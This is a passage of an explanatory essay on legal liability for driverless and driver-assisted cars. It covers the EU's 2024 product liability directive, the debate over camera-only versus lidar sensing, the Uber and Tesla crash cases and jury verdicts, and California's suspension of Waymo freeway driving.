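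### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union has partly settled these questions by legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026". The 1985 directive covers only products from before that date, so neither would have applied to a product launched on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this by changing the date to 8 December.

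Software counts as a product under the new directive. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect", or if it falls short of a legal safety requirement. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the word "entitled" should stop a company from lowering the standard just by getting people used to bad driving. Courts must also consider any recall and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

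Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that "an obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The 1985 directive had no such rule. The new directive's introductory recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where it would be unnecessarily burdensome to make the injured person prove a defect (Council of the European Union, 2024).

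Courts will have to decide whether a car that drives between cones is like an exploding bottle. Roadworks are an ordinary circumstance, and anyone watching would think something had gone wrong with the car. But the recital covers cases where nobody disputes the defect, and a carmaker might well dispute this one, for example by arguing that the crew laid the cones out confusingly. A car that braked hard and still hit a child would be much less like the bottle.

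Even without an obvious malfunction, the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI works to use this rule. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or if its product lacks data-logging equipment that the law requires.

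The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere at the time, whatever the company itself knew. It would struggle to prove this about cones, but would have a better chance with the green balloon. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

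The new rules do not require proof of fault. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers renewed calls for similar legislation.

A driverless car that entered service before 9 December 2026 normally stays under the 1985 directive. But according to the new directive's recitals, a product that is substantially modified by a software update should be treated as reaching the market on the date of the update. The new presumptions could therefore apply to older cars whose makers substantially modify them through software updates.

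## Does human-like sensing earn human-like excuses?

Human drivers sometimes escape blame because of glare, darkness or a pedestrian who appeared too late. A company whose cars have lidar can seldom use darkness as an excuse, so some people have concluded that it would be legally safer to build a car that perceives the road only as well as people do. The argument has four steps:

1. A camera-only car gets the same view of the road as a human driver.
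2. It therefore fails in the same situations as a human driver.
3. People and courts forgive human drivers for those failures.
4. They will forgive the car too.

If this were right, a camera-only car could be easier to defend in court than one with lidar, even if it crashed more often. But the first three claims are only partly true. Even if they were completely true, the fourth would not follow, because a machine with the same view as a person can react sooner.

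### A forum theory and Tesla's own reasons

The argument circulates mainly on internet forums. In February 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discussed *Sub-$200 Lidar could reshuffle auto sensor economics*, an article about falling lidar prices. One user suggested that Tesla had avoided lidar because a camera-only car would make the same mistakes that people do. Others replied that similar sensors do not guarantee similar crashes, and that a lawyer would point out that other companies' cars could detect the obstacle.

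A related theory from another forum is that a jury can only really understand video. If the lidar and the cameras disagreed and the car followed the lidar, the video might make a correct decision look like a mistake. Someone replied that software can also turn lidar data into pictures.

Tesla gave different reasons in public. At an investor event on 22 April 2019, Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and compared the extra sensors to expensive appendixes, as Miller recounts. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, said that everyone in the audience had driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes. He argued that signs, traffic lights and lane markings are made for people to look at, so cameras can capture what a driver needs to know. He thought lidar was a crutch that gave engineers a false sense of progress.

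Cost also mattered. In 2019 the sensors and computers on a Waymo may have cost more than $100,000, compared with perhaps $2,000 on a Tesla. Cheap hardware let Tesla put cameras on every car it sold, and those cars collected the driving data used to train its software. Karpathy later discussed the decision with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and a viewer complained in a Hacker News comment quoted by HN Theater that his answer was mainly about cost.

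Neither man mentioned lawsuits in Miller's account. Cost and confidence in software are enough to explain why Tesla chose cameras, and there is no evidence that it did so to win sympathy in court, though a company can have motives it does not announce.

Karpathy's argument would also make a poor legal defence. One user in the Hacker News discussion took Tesla's position to be that a person watching footage of a crash can see how the car could have avoided it. This is a reasonable case for leaving out lidar, since it implies that better software would have been enough. But it also implies that a human driver with the same view would have done better. Tesla could argue that the cameras captured enough to drive safely or that nobody could have seen the danger, but not both about the same crash.

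### Cameras and eyes

FL33TW00D, another Hacker News user, called human drivers an "existence proof" that a car can navigate by camera. Someone replied that birds prove that flapping-wing aircraft are possible, yet engineers found easier ways to fly. The proof also depends on the human brain, which interprets what the eyes see.

Cameras avoid some defects of the eye, such as the blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. However, Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar* (2025) explains that the retina starts processing the image before it reaches the brain, and that the eye and brain together are very good at picking out objects. Eyes have separate cells for dim light and for colour, and Miller thinks cameras still cannot match them in the dark. Drivers also hear sirens, feel the tyres lose grip and guess from a pedestrian's face whether she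 is about to cross.

Cameras have advantages over human eyes. Tesla's recent cars have eight exterior cameras, which cover every direction at once and never get tired. A human driver has to look away from the road ahead to check a blind spot.

Judging distance is harder. The size of an object in an image depends on its height divided by its distance, so an adult 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres looks as tall as a toddler of 0.85 metres at 25 metres. Software can use shading, perspective and body proportions to tell them apart, but Leaf Jiang says in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that such cues are not always reliable. Jiang's company sells a rival camera system that measures distance by triangulation. Mistaking the toddler for the adult could be fatal, because a car going 20 metres per second (45 mph) cannot stop in 25 metres but can easily stop in 50 if it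 reacts quickly.

Even the label "camera-only" is inexact. Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and 2022, but Miller reports that it quietly added a high-resolution radar unit to its newer hardware in late 2023. However, he describes the Cybercab, Tesla's planned robotaxi, as having only cameras.

A camera-only car perceives some things better than a person and others worse. If its cameras are worse than healthy eyes at night, it resembles a driver who needs glasses, and negligence law does not excuse a driver who cannot see well enough.

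### A white trailer against a bright sky

The May 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a trailer, seems to fit the forum argument best. Tesla said publicly that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. This describes the driver and the software as failing in the same way, although Tesla did not argue that people should therefore judge them the same way.

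The bright sky is a weak excuse for a human driver, because NHTSA's reconstruction found that the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a car covers 210 metres in that time, while an attentive driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would stop in about 110 metres. Almost nobody who is watching the road drives into the side of a lorry in daylight, so the software's mistake looks more like a non-human error than an ordinary failure of sight.

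The camera system failed in the same way in the 2019 Florida crash, according to Miller. An ordinary driver could not have learned from the first crash the way an engineer could.

NHTSA cleared Autopilot of fault in the 2016 crash and praised its overall safety benefits (Fortune, 2020). But Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the decision does not show that a regulator would forgive a driverless car for the same crash.

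### Driving on without seeing

Crashes in glare and fog are better evidence that cameras and people fail in the same conditions. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which is driver assistance despite its name, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of the crashes, near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, a 71-year-old woman. The car was going at highway speed when the sun apparently blinded its camera, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm.

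Most drivers have been dazzled by a low sun and could sympathise. But a dazzled driver is supposed to slow down or stop, and Miller notes that people typically do slow down. He also describes a Waymo that encountered dense fog in San Francisco, found a safe place to pull over and ended the trip, which would also keep a dazzled driver from crashing.

NHTSA was therefore asking whether the system could "detect and respond appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions", not just whether the cameras could see. The agency stepped up its inquiry in March 2026, which *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026) connects to the lack of lidar. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system had either not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras or not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also described crashes in which the system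 lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than it reported. An investigation does not prove that the cars are defective, but these details weaken glare as an excuse.

A driver dazzled by the sun usually knows that she cannot see and that the glare may be hiding something, and a careful driver allows for it. Software needs its own way to detect that an image is useless. Without one, the car shares a human weakness but cannot take the precautions that make it forgivable in a person.

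People's leniency towards drivers also does not always depend on sight. George McGee killed a young woman and permanently injured her boyfriend in Florida while using Tesla's driver assistance, and his only punishment was a $1,000 fine, according to a post on Marquette Law School's blog. He also settled a civil claim for an undisclosed sum. A driver who receives a light criminal penalty may still have to pay compensation, which is what a car company would most want to avoid.

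### The crashes that sight does not explain

Most crashes by human drivers have little to do with poor eyesight. An NHTSA survey cited by Marchant and Bazzi attributed 94% of crashes to human choice or error. The usual causes include drinking, distraction, drowsiness and speeding. Software doesn't have these lapses, so if a camera-only car failed only when an attentive person could not see, it should crash far less often than people do.

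Tesla's early robotaxis do not seem to have managed this. They started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and Miller reports three crashes in about the first 7,000 miles. The journalist Fred Lambert later put their crash rate at four times that of human drivers; *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) discusses his articles. In the summer of 2026, Musk told investors that safety was the constraint on expanding the service, according to *More On Robotaxis* (2026).

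These comparisons are rough, because three crashes are too few to establish a rate and people often do not report minor bumps that a robotaxi company must report. But if a system that is always sober and attentive does crash as often as people, at least some of its crashes must have causes that would not make an attentive person crash.

One likely cause is that software performs poorly in scenes it has rarely encountered. Miller's examples are a fallen tree, an oddly shaped truck and construction equipment. Lidar can help because it detects a solid object even if the software can't identify it.

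Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued against camera-only driving in an August 2026 talk to start-up founders, as Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports. He agreed that people prove it is possible to drive by sight, and said that cameras would be a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for a car that only had to match human performance. But he argued that cars with "weak sensing" improve quickly at first and then stop improving well before they are safe enough to be fully driverless. Using different kinds of sensors also protects against simple physical failures, such as a leaf covering a camera.

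Waymo sells rides in cars with lidar, so it has an interest in this argument, and the report of Dolgov's talk gives no figures for where the improvement stops. Readers of the article objected that human crashes come mostly from bad judgment, so a camera-only car could be much safer than people just by paying attention. Both claims could be true, because constant attention could prevent most of the crashes that people cause, while the rest could still be hard to prevent without better sensors.

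Lidar does not make a car drive sensibly either. Waymo's cars had lidar when they drove between the cones in California. A commenter on the cheap-lidar article argued that lidar does not help a car predict when a pedestrian is about to cross. A car can make mistakes that human drivers would not, whether it relies on cameras alone or also has lidar.

### A pedestrian at 40 metres

Suppose, however, that a camera-only car had exactly the same view as a person. Two identical cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, one driven by a human and the other by software. In each case, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry 40 metres ahead. Both cars can brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

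A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking begins plus its braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. Here the braking distance is 400 ÷ 14, or about 29 metres, for both cars.

The human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and travels 30 metres in that time, leaving 10 metres to brake. The square of the speed at impact is 400 − (2 × 7 × 10) = 260, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 16 metres per second, or 36 mph. The software takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the car travels 6 metres in that time. It stops after about 35 metres in total, 5 metres short of her.

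The outcome depends on how far away the pedestrian is when she comes into view:

| Pedestrian becomes visible at | Human driver reacting in 1.5 seconds | Software reacting in 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | Hits her at 20 m/s, before braking begins | Hits her at about 12 m/s |
| 40 metres | Hits her at about 16 m/s | Stops with 5 metres to spare |
| 60 metres | Stops with 1 metre to spare | Stops with 25 metres to spare |

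If the pedestrian steps out between about 35 and 59 metres ahead, the human driver cannot stop in time but the software can. A jury might forgive the driver for hitting her if he had no reason to expect anyone to step out. It would not have the same reason to forgive a driverless car that hit her at that distance, because the car could see her just as well and start braking 1.2 seconds sooner.

The 0.3-second reaction time is an assumption, and a real system may need longer. Miller points out that a car relying on cameras may have to compare several images before it can estimate a distance. In this example, the car stops in time only if it starts braking within 0.57 seconds. At 0.6 seconds it would hit the pedestrian at about 3 metres per second, and at 1.3 seconds it would hit her at 14 metres per second, nearly as fast as the human driver would. The company could not fairly blame such a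 crash on the view and would have to explain why its software was so slow.

If the pedestrian appears at 25 metres, neither car can stop in time. The company would still have to explain itself if its car did not brake at all. Both drivers might also have to explain why they were passing a parked lorry at 45 mph if there were signs that people were about.

Rachlinski and Wistrich's taxi experiment comes closest to directly testing whether judges extend a human excuse to a machine. When a reflection fooled the driver, judges excused a driverless taxi less than a human driver. The judges did not learn whether the driverless taxi used only cameras. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people forgive a car more readily when they know it was built to perceive the road by sight alone.

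Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, doubted in 2015 that a jury would be forgiving. Higginbotham (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars will make terrible defendants*, reports his view that a company cannot plead ignorance if its car has 17 cameras and is covered in other sensors. It can't plead confusion either, because the other side can examine the code. If the company argued that its car had done the right thing 999 times out of 1,000, Norvig expected the opposing lawyer to answer, "we're not trying those cases, we're trying this case". Most of this also applies to a car with only cameras. Such a car leaves a recording, whereas there may be nothing to contradict a human driver's account of what she saw and felt.

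The recording can also help the company. If cameras do worse than eyes in the dark, night-time footage may look darker than the road would have looked to a driver. Jurors who see the pedestrian appear out of the dark could conclude that nobody would have seen her, even if an attentive driver would have.

One Slashdot reader argued that we can anticipate and prepare for the mistakes human drivers make, but are surprised by mistakes a person would never make. This might explain why people care about the type of mistake as well as what the car can see. A pedestrian who sees a driver squinting into the sun may wait at the kerb, but she cannot tell that a car's software has mistaken a trailer for the sky. This is one reader's opinion, not evidence, but if it is right, camera-only cars would earn this sympathy only when their mistakes were recognisably human, which they often are not.

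### What Uber's car detected in Tempe

When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, darkness at first seemed to excuse the car. The day after the crash, the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, suggested that a human driver would also have struggled to avoid Herzberg, because she had come out of the shadows into the road.

But according to the car's records, the lidar's first detection came six seconds before the crash. At slightly under 20 metres per second, that gave the car roughly 120 metres, three times as far as in the example above and more than enough to stop.

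The software failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian for more than four seconds of that time, according to Visual Expert, a website about human perception in accidents. It identified her about 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before alerting the person in the driver's seat. Uber had built in the delay to reduce false alarms.

The car was travelling at 20 metres per second and was 24 metres away when the software identified her. If it had begun braking at full force then, it would have hit her at about 8 metres per second. After the one-second delay, only 4 metres were left, and even immediate full braking would have slowed the car only to between 18 and 19 metres per second. Because the automatic braking was disabled, braking depended on a human responding to an alert that came 0.2 seconds before the crash.

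Uber's safety driver was allegedly watching a video on her phone. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's early self-driving project, puts the core of the blame on this in *New NTSB report is out*, his commentary on the investigators' documents. But he also criticises Uber for choosing bad safety drivers and for putting only one in each car when similar teams used two. He concludes that a system in such a poor state should not have been on the road with one safety driver, and in many ways not even with two.

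People often fail to see hazards in the dark, so darkness would have been a plausible excuse for a human driver. It could not excuse the Uber, which had detected Herzberg anyway. The software also failed in a way that an attentive person would not have. A person who noticed something large moving into her lane 120 metres ahead would slow down long before deciding whether it was a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle.

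Darkness did not excuse the car because it had better information than an ordinary human driver would have had. A human driver with perfect night vision who watched Herzberg for six seconds and kept going would have been at least as blameworthy, so the case doesn't show that anyone blamed Uber more because its driver was a machine.

### Do better sensors raise the standard?

Suppose a camera-only driverless car had been in the same crash and had detected Herzberg just before hitting her. If the car were judged only on how well it drove given what it could perceive, its maker would be in a better position than Uber was. The superior-skill rule supports the same conclusion, since it covers only the abilities a driver already has.

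Herzberg's family would then ask why the car had no lidar. They could rely on *The T.J. Hooper* in a negligence case, or present a car with lidar as a reasonable alternative design in a product liability case. Without the sensor, they could no longer claim that the company ignored a warning, but they would have a stronger claim that it made sure there would be no warning.

Marchant and Bazzi expect all driverless cars to face higher standards because of what they can do. Even if another driver or a pedestrian caused a crash, a victim may argue that the car's sensors and quick reactions should have prevented it or made it less severe. They compare this argument to existing claims that a car should protect its occupants in a collision, whoever caused it. They warn that manufacturers could pay more in total even as crashes decrease.

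They also describe a dilemma in the Uber case. If a human driver would have killed Herzberg too, making Uber pay holds its car to a higher standard than human drivers, which could delay cars that are safer overall. But if the law is meant to make products as safe as they reasonably can be, Uber should pay for disabling a safety system it already had. The second argument is much stronger here because Uber could have restored the braking without inventing anything. It would be weaker against a company whose car used every sensor properly and still failed to recognise something strange.

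The cost of lidar is central for a company that leaves it out. According to Miller, lidar units cost more than $75,000 in 2007 but only about $500 by 2020, and Contrary Research reports that the Chinese maker Hesai now charges around $200. Dolgov says the cost objection has a short shelf life. If one $200 unit per car were enough, it would pay for itself by preventing a single $10 million loss in every 50,000 cars, compared with one in every 10,000 for the $1,000 sensor in the earlier example.

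One cheap lidar sensor is probably not enough for a driverless car. A Hacker News commenter said the sub-$200 sensor in the article had a short range and was useful at best for parking. Miller cites industry projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, might add $2,000 to $3,000 to the cost of a car by 2030. At $2,500 per car, the sensors would have to prevent one $10 million loss for every 4,000 cars to break even. A reader of Templeton's article *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* argued that even $1,000 was questionable, because it was unclear how many crashes lidar would have prevented.

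The four crashes that started NHTSA's inquiry show how much depends on that number. If lidar would have prevented all four and each had cost $10 million, the saving spread over 2.4 million vehicles would be about $17 per car, far less than the price of any lidar. The $10 million is generous, since only one of the crashes is known to have killed anyone. But the estimate may still be too low, because not every owner used Full Self-Driving, Tesla may have missed some crashes, and the human drivers had presumably taken over many times when the cameras were failing. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so the same weakness in its cameras would cause more crashes and strengthen the case for lidar.

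## What have juries decided in real cases?

Juries have decided only a few cases about cars that steer themselves. The three most useful trials all concern Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla won two in California in 2023 and lost the third in Miami in August 2025. Because Autopilot is driver assistance, Tesla could blame a human who was supposed to be watching the road in all three. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict on a crash by a driverless car, whether from Waymo, Cruise, Amazon's Zoox or Tesla's robotaxi service.

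### Two verdicts for Tesla

Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a kerb with Autopilot on, and she said the airbag broke her jaw. She alleged that Autopilot steered towards ordinary obstacles, had too few cameras and sensors to detect them, and did not stay in its lane (Tam and Ozurovich, 2023, *Autonomous vehicles*). Steering into a kerb in plain view is close to the kind of error human drivers do not make.

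The Los Angeles jury found for Tesla in April 2023. Under the consumer expectations test, it decided that Autopilot had performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. It also found that Tesla had not made a false statement to Hsu or deliberately hidden anything from her. Tam and Ozurovich, who work in a law firm's product liability group, report that Tesla's warning that drivers must take control when necessary persuaded jurors. The jurors saw Autopilot as assisting a driver who remained in charge.

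An obvious driving mistake should help a plaintiff under the consumer expectations test, but it did not help Hsu, because jurors expected her to correct it. A driverless-car company could not argue that its passenger should have corrected the car's mistake.

The Riverside case concerned a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles, hit a palm tree and caught fire, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had turned the wheel too sharply. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on. In October 2023 the jury found that the car had no manufacturing defect.

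The jury cleared Tesla by nine votes to three, the smallest majority that can decide a civil case in California, on the fourth day of deliberations, although Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says it "had no trouble" doing so. The two sides disagreed about whether the software was steering, so the verdict is weak evidence of how jurors judge a machine's mistakes.

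### The Miami verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned George McGee, the Florida driver whose only criminal penalty was a $1,000 fine. On 25 April 2019 he was driving home from work with Autopilot on. He was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

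The plaintiffs alleged three design defects, which Tesla (2025) lists in the motion it filed after the trial:

- Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without cross traffic, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road.
- Autopilot did too little to make drivers pay attention. It checked for a hand on the steering wheel, and some owners fooled it with an orange or a water bottle. If a driver ignored its warnings it switched itself off, but only until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. This had happened to McGee 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.
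- The automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane, so it did not brake for the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs also alleged that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. The complaints about roads and attention concern how Tesla managed its human drivers, and only the braking complaint concerns how the machine itself behaved.

According to Quimbee's summary of *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. If so, the car resembled the Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg, because it did not act on useful information it had. A person who had noticed all of that would have braked. But Autopilot was not meant to stop at junctions, and Tesla's instructions warned drivers not to use it where there were stop signs.

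Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented a crash at that speed, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable car with all the features they wanted. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, launched in 2017, already had some of those features. It worked only on mapped freeways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

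### A third of the fault and most of the bill

The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who had already settled for an undisclosed sum. It valued the losses of Benavides's estate and Angulo at about $129 million, and Tesla owes a third of that. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's share as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total, more than the full value the jury put on the losses.

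In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in July in support of Tesla. The states want the court to throw out the verdict or else limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. They say Florida law sets that limit and the trial court did not apply it. Tesla argued in its 2025 motion that the US Constitution limits punitive damages further, to no more than its share of the compensation. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

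| If the appeals court | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Applies the limit of three times | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| Removes punitive damages | $42.6 million | none | $42.6 million |
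| Reverses on liability | none | none | nothing |

Tesla's best legal argument may be that it should owe no punitive damages at all. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled them out in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a trailer. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases is materially identical.

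Whether the car was defective is a closer question. Florida judges a design by what was known when the car was made, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the missing features were not standard in 2019. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind. That is a fair objection to the complaint about braking, but it does not answer the complaint that Autopilot worked on roads where Tesla itself said drivers should not use it.

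The Chamber and Tesla both warn that the verdict will discourage safety features. Their argument is weaker because Autopilot is not clearly a safety feature. IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*.

### What may have persuaded the jurors

No juror seems to have explained the Miami verdict in public, so the best account of what persuaded the jury comes from Tesla, which lost. Tesla blames evidence that it says the judge should have excluded, about what happened to the crash data, Elon Musk's statements on self-driving cars, and other Autopilot crashes.

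Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. Tesla says the judge found before the trial that it had not acted in bad faith. But Electrek reports that in October 2025, two months after the verdict, the court sanctioned Tesla for violations the court called "willful" and "deliberate". Marchant and Bazzi had noted that some of the largest past awards came from juries who believed a company had hidden a danger. The Miami verdict fits that pattern, although the missing data may have mattered less than Tesla thinks.

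The marketing evidence was more directly connected to the crash. Musk had said that Tesla's cars had "superhuman sensors" and that Autopilot was safer than a human driver. Tesla told viewers of a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and it later emerged that the company had staged the footage. McGee testified that he "trusted the technology too much" and had believed the car would warn him and brake for anything in front of it. His testimony linked Tesla's claims to his own inattention, so jurors could blame the company for part of what he did.

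Hsu's jury accepted Tesla's warnings, but the jury in Miami did not consider them enough. One likely reason is that Hsu was the driver the warnings were addressed to, while Benavides and Angulo were standing at the side of a road and had not agreed to anything. Marquette Law School notes that theirs was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party.

### Do the verdicts match the experiments?

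Awad and colleagues found that people tend to blame the human more when a human and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake. All three juries also blamed the human more. When a machine drove with a human as backup, study participants rated the machine a little under 60 out of 100 and the human about 17 points higher. Treating those ratings as shares of fault gives a rough prediction of about 44% for the machine. The Miami jury gave Tesla less, 33%, which is unsurprising given how badly McGee was driving.

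Awad and colleagues also worried that juries would let makers of faulty driver assistance off too lightly. The California verdicts are consistent with that worry but do not confirm it, because Autopilot may not have been defective in either case. In Miami, the jury blamed the driver more than the company but still punished the company severely.

None of the experiments on shared driving covered punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of the Miami award. The jury also valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, though his lawyers had asked for $54 million. Nobody knows what the jury would have awarded if McGee had been driving an ordinary car, so the verdict can't show that Tesla received extra blame, let alone that it did so because the error was strange.

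### The cases that settled

Tesla has settled most of the other fatal cases. Electrek (2026) reports that it turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*. Leaving aside legal fees and publicity, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought the chance of a $243 million verdict was below about one in four. Tesla has been more willing to settle since then.

One of the settled cases would have tested whether a camera-based car can be excused for failing in a way human drivers also do. In 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving killed Johna Story, a pedestrian, in sun glare in Arizona. She had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had already crashed because of the glare, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Tesla would have had a strong excuse,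 because human drivers had just failed in the same light on the same stretch of road. The daughter could have answered that a careful driver who cannot see slows down. By July 2026 the case had settled on undisclosed terms.

Another case would have put Tesla's marketing before a jury again. In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway at about 70 mph, killing Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez and seriously injuring his brother. An attentive person would hardly ever drive into a fire truck. But the ruling that shaped the case concerned the name "Autopilot", which Judge Vince Chhabria found "plausibly misleading" in May 2025 when he let the fraud claims go ahead. Tesla settled in September 2026, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Lambert also says Tesla lost badly the one time it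 let a fatal case reach a jury, but this overlooks Tesla's win in Riverside.

The cases that reach juries are not a representative sample, because companies usually settle the ones they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win. If their lawyers believe that jurors are harsher on errors a human driver would not make, they will settle those cases first, and the belief will go untested.

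### Driverless cars and the missing jury

The clearest case of an injury from a non-human error ended in a settlement. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then failed to detect that she was underneath, drove on and dragged her more than 20 feet. General Motors, which owned Cruise, reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million.

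That crash involved both kinds of mistake. Many people would forgive a human driver who hit someone thrown in front of the car, but hardly anyone who knew they had just run over a woman would drive on with her under the car. A trial might have put separate values on the injuries from the impact and those from the dragging, but the case settled for a single sum. Even a trial would not have isolated jurors' reaction to the dragging, because Cruise also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which would probably have angered them too.

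Other cases go to arbitration, which has no jury and is usually private. Gino Wilkins sued Cruise and General Motors over an injury he suffered as a passenger in a driverless Cruise. In July 2026 a California appeals court sent the dispute to arbitration because he had accepted Cruise's terms when he signed up for the app, according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*. Cowan (2026) warns fellow trial lawyers in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* that Waymo's terms of use also restrict where riders can bring claims. Tesla's purchase agreement requires binding arbitration too, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. Waymo does not disclose its settlements, so outsiders cannot tell whether it pays more for strange errors than for ordinary ones.

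Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars have not agreed to a robotaxi company's terms, so their cases are the most likely to reach a jury. Jenifer Hanki has sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, in San Francisco. She says that in February 2025 she was cycling in a marked bicycle lane when a Waymo passenger opened a rear door in front of her. She hit the door, and the fall threw her into a second Waymo that was moving into the lane. She alleges negligence and strict product liability, including that Waymo's Safe Exit system did not properly warn the passenger that she was coming. As of October 2026, Waymo's liability had not been proven.

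Passengers in ordinary taxis also open doors into cyclists, so this crash is not particularly strange. If the case goes to trial, jurors may have to decide whether the software should have acted like a careful taxi driver, who checks the mirror and tells the passenger to wait.

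## How do regulators judge cars that are safer on average but make strange mistakes?

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on freeways. On 5 November, three Waymos had driven into a work zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, another had tried to get past police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

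The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the cars had kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo had stopped its freeway rides in May, after its cars entered closed zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It recalled the cars to update their software and began resuming the rides in late July. About three months later, the cars made the same kind of mistake.

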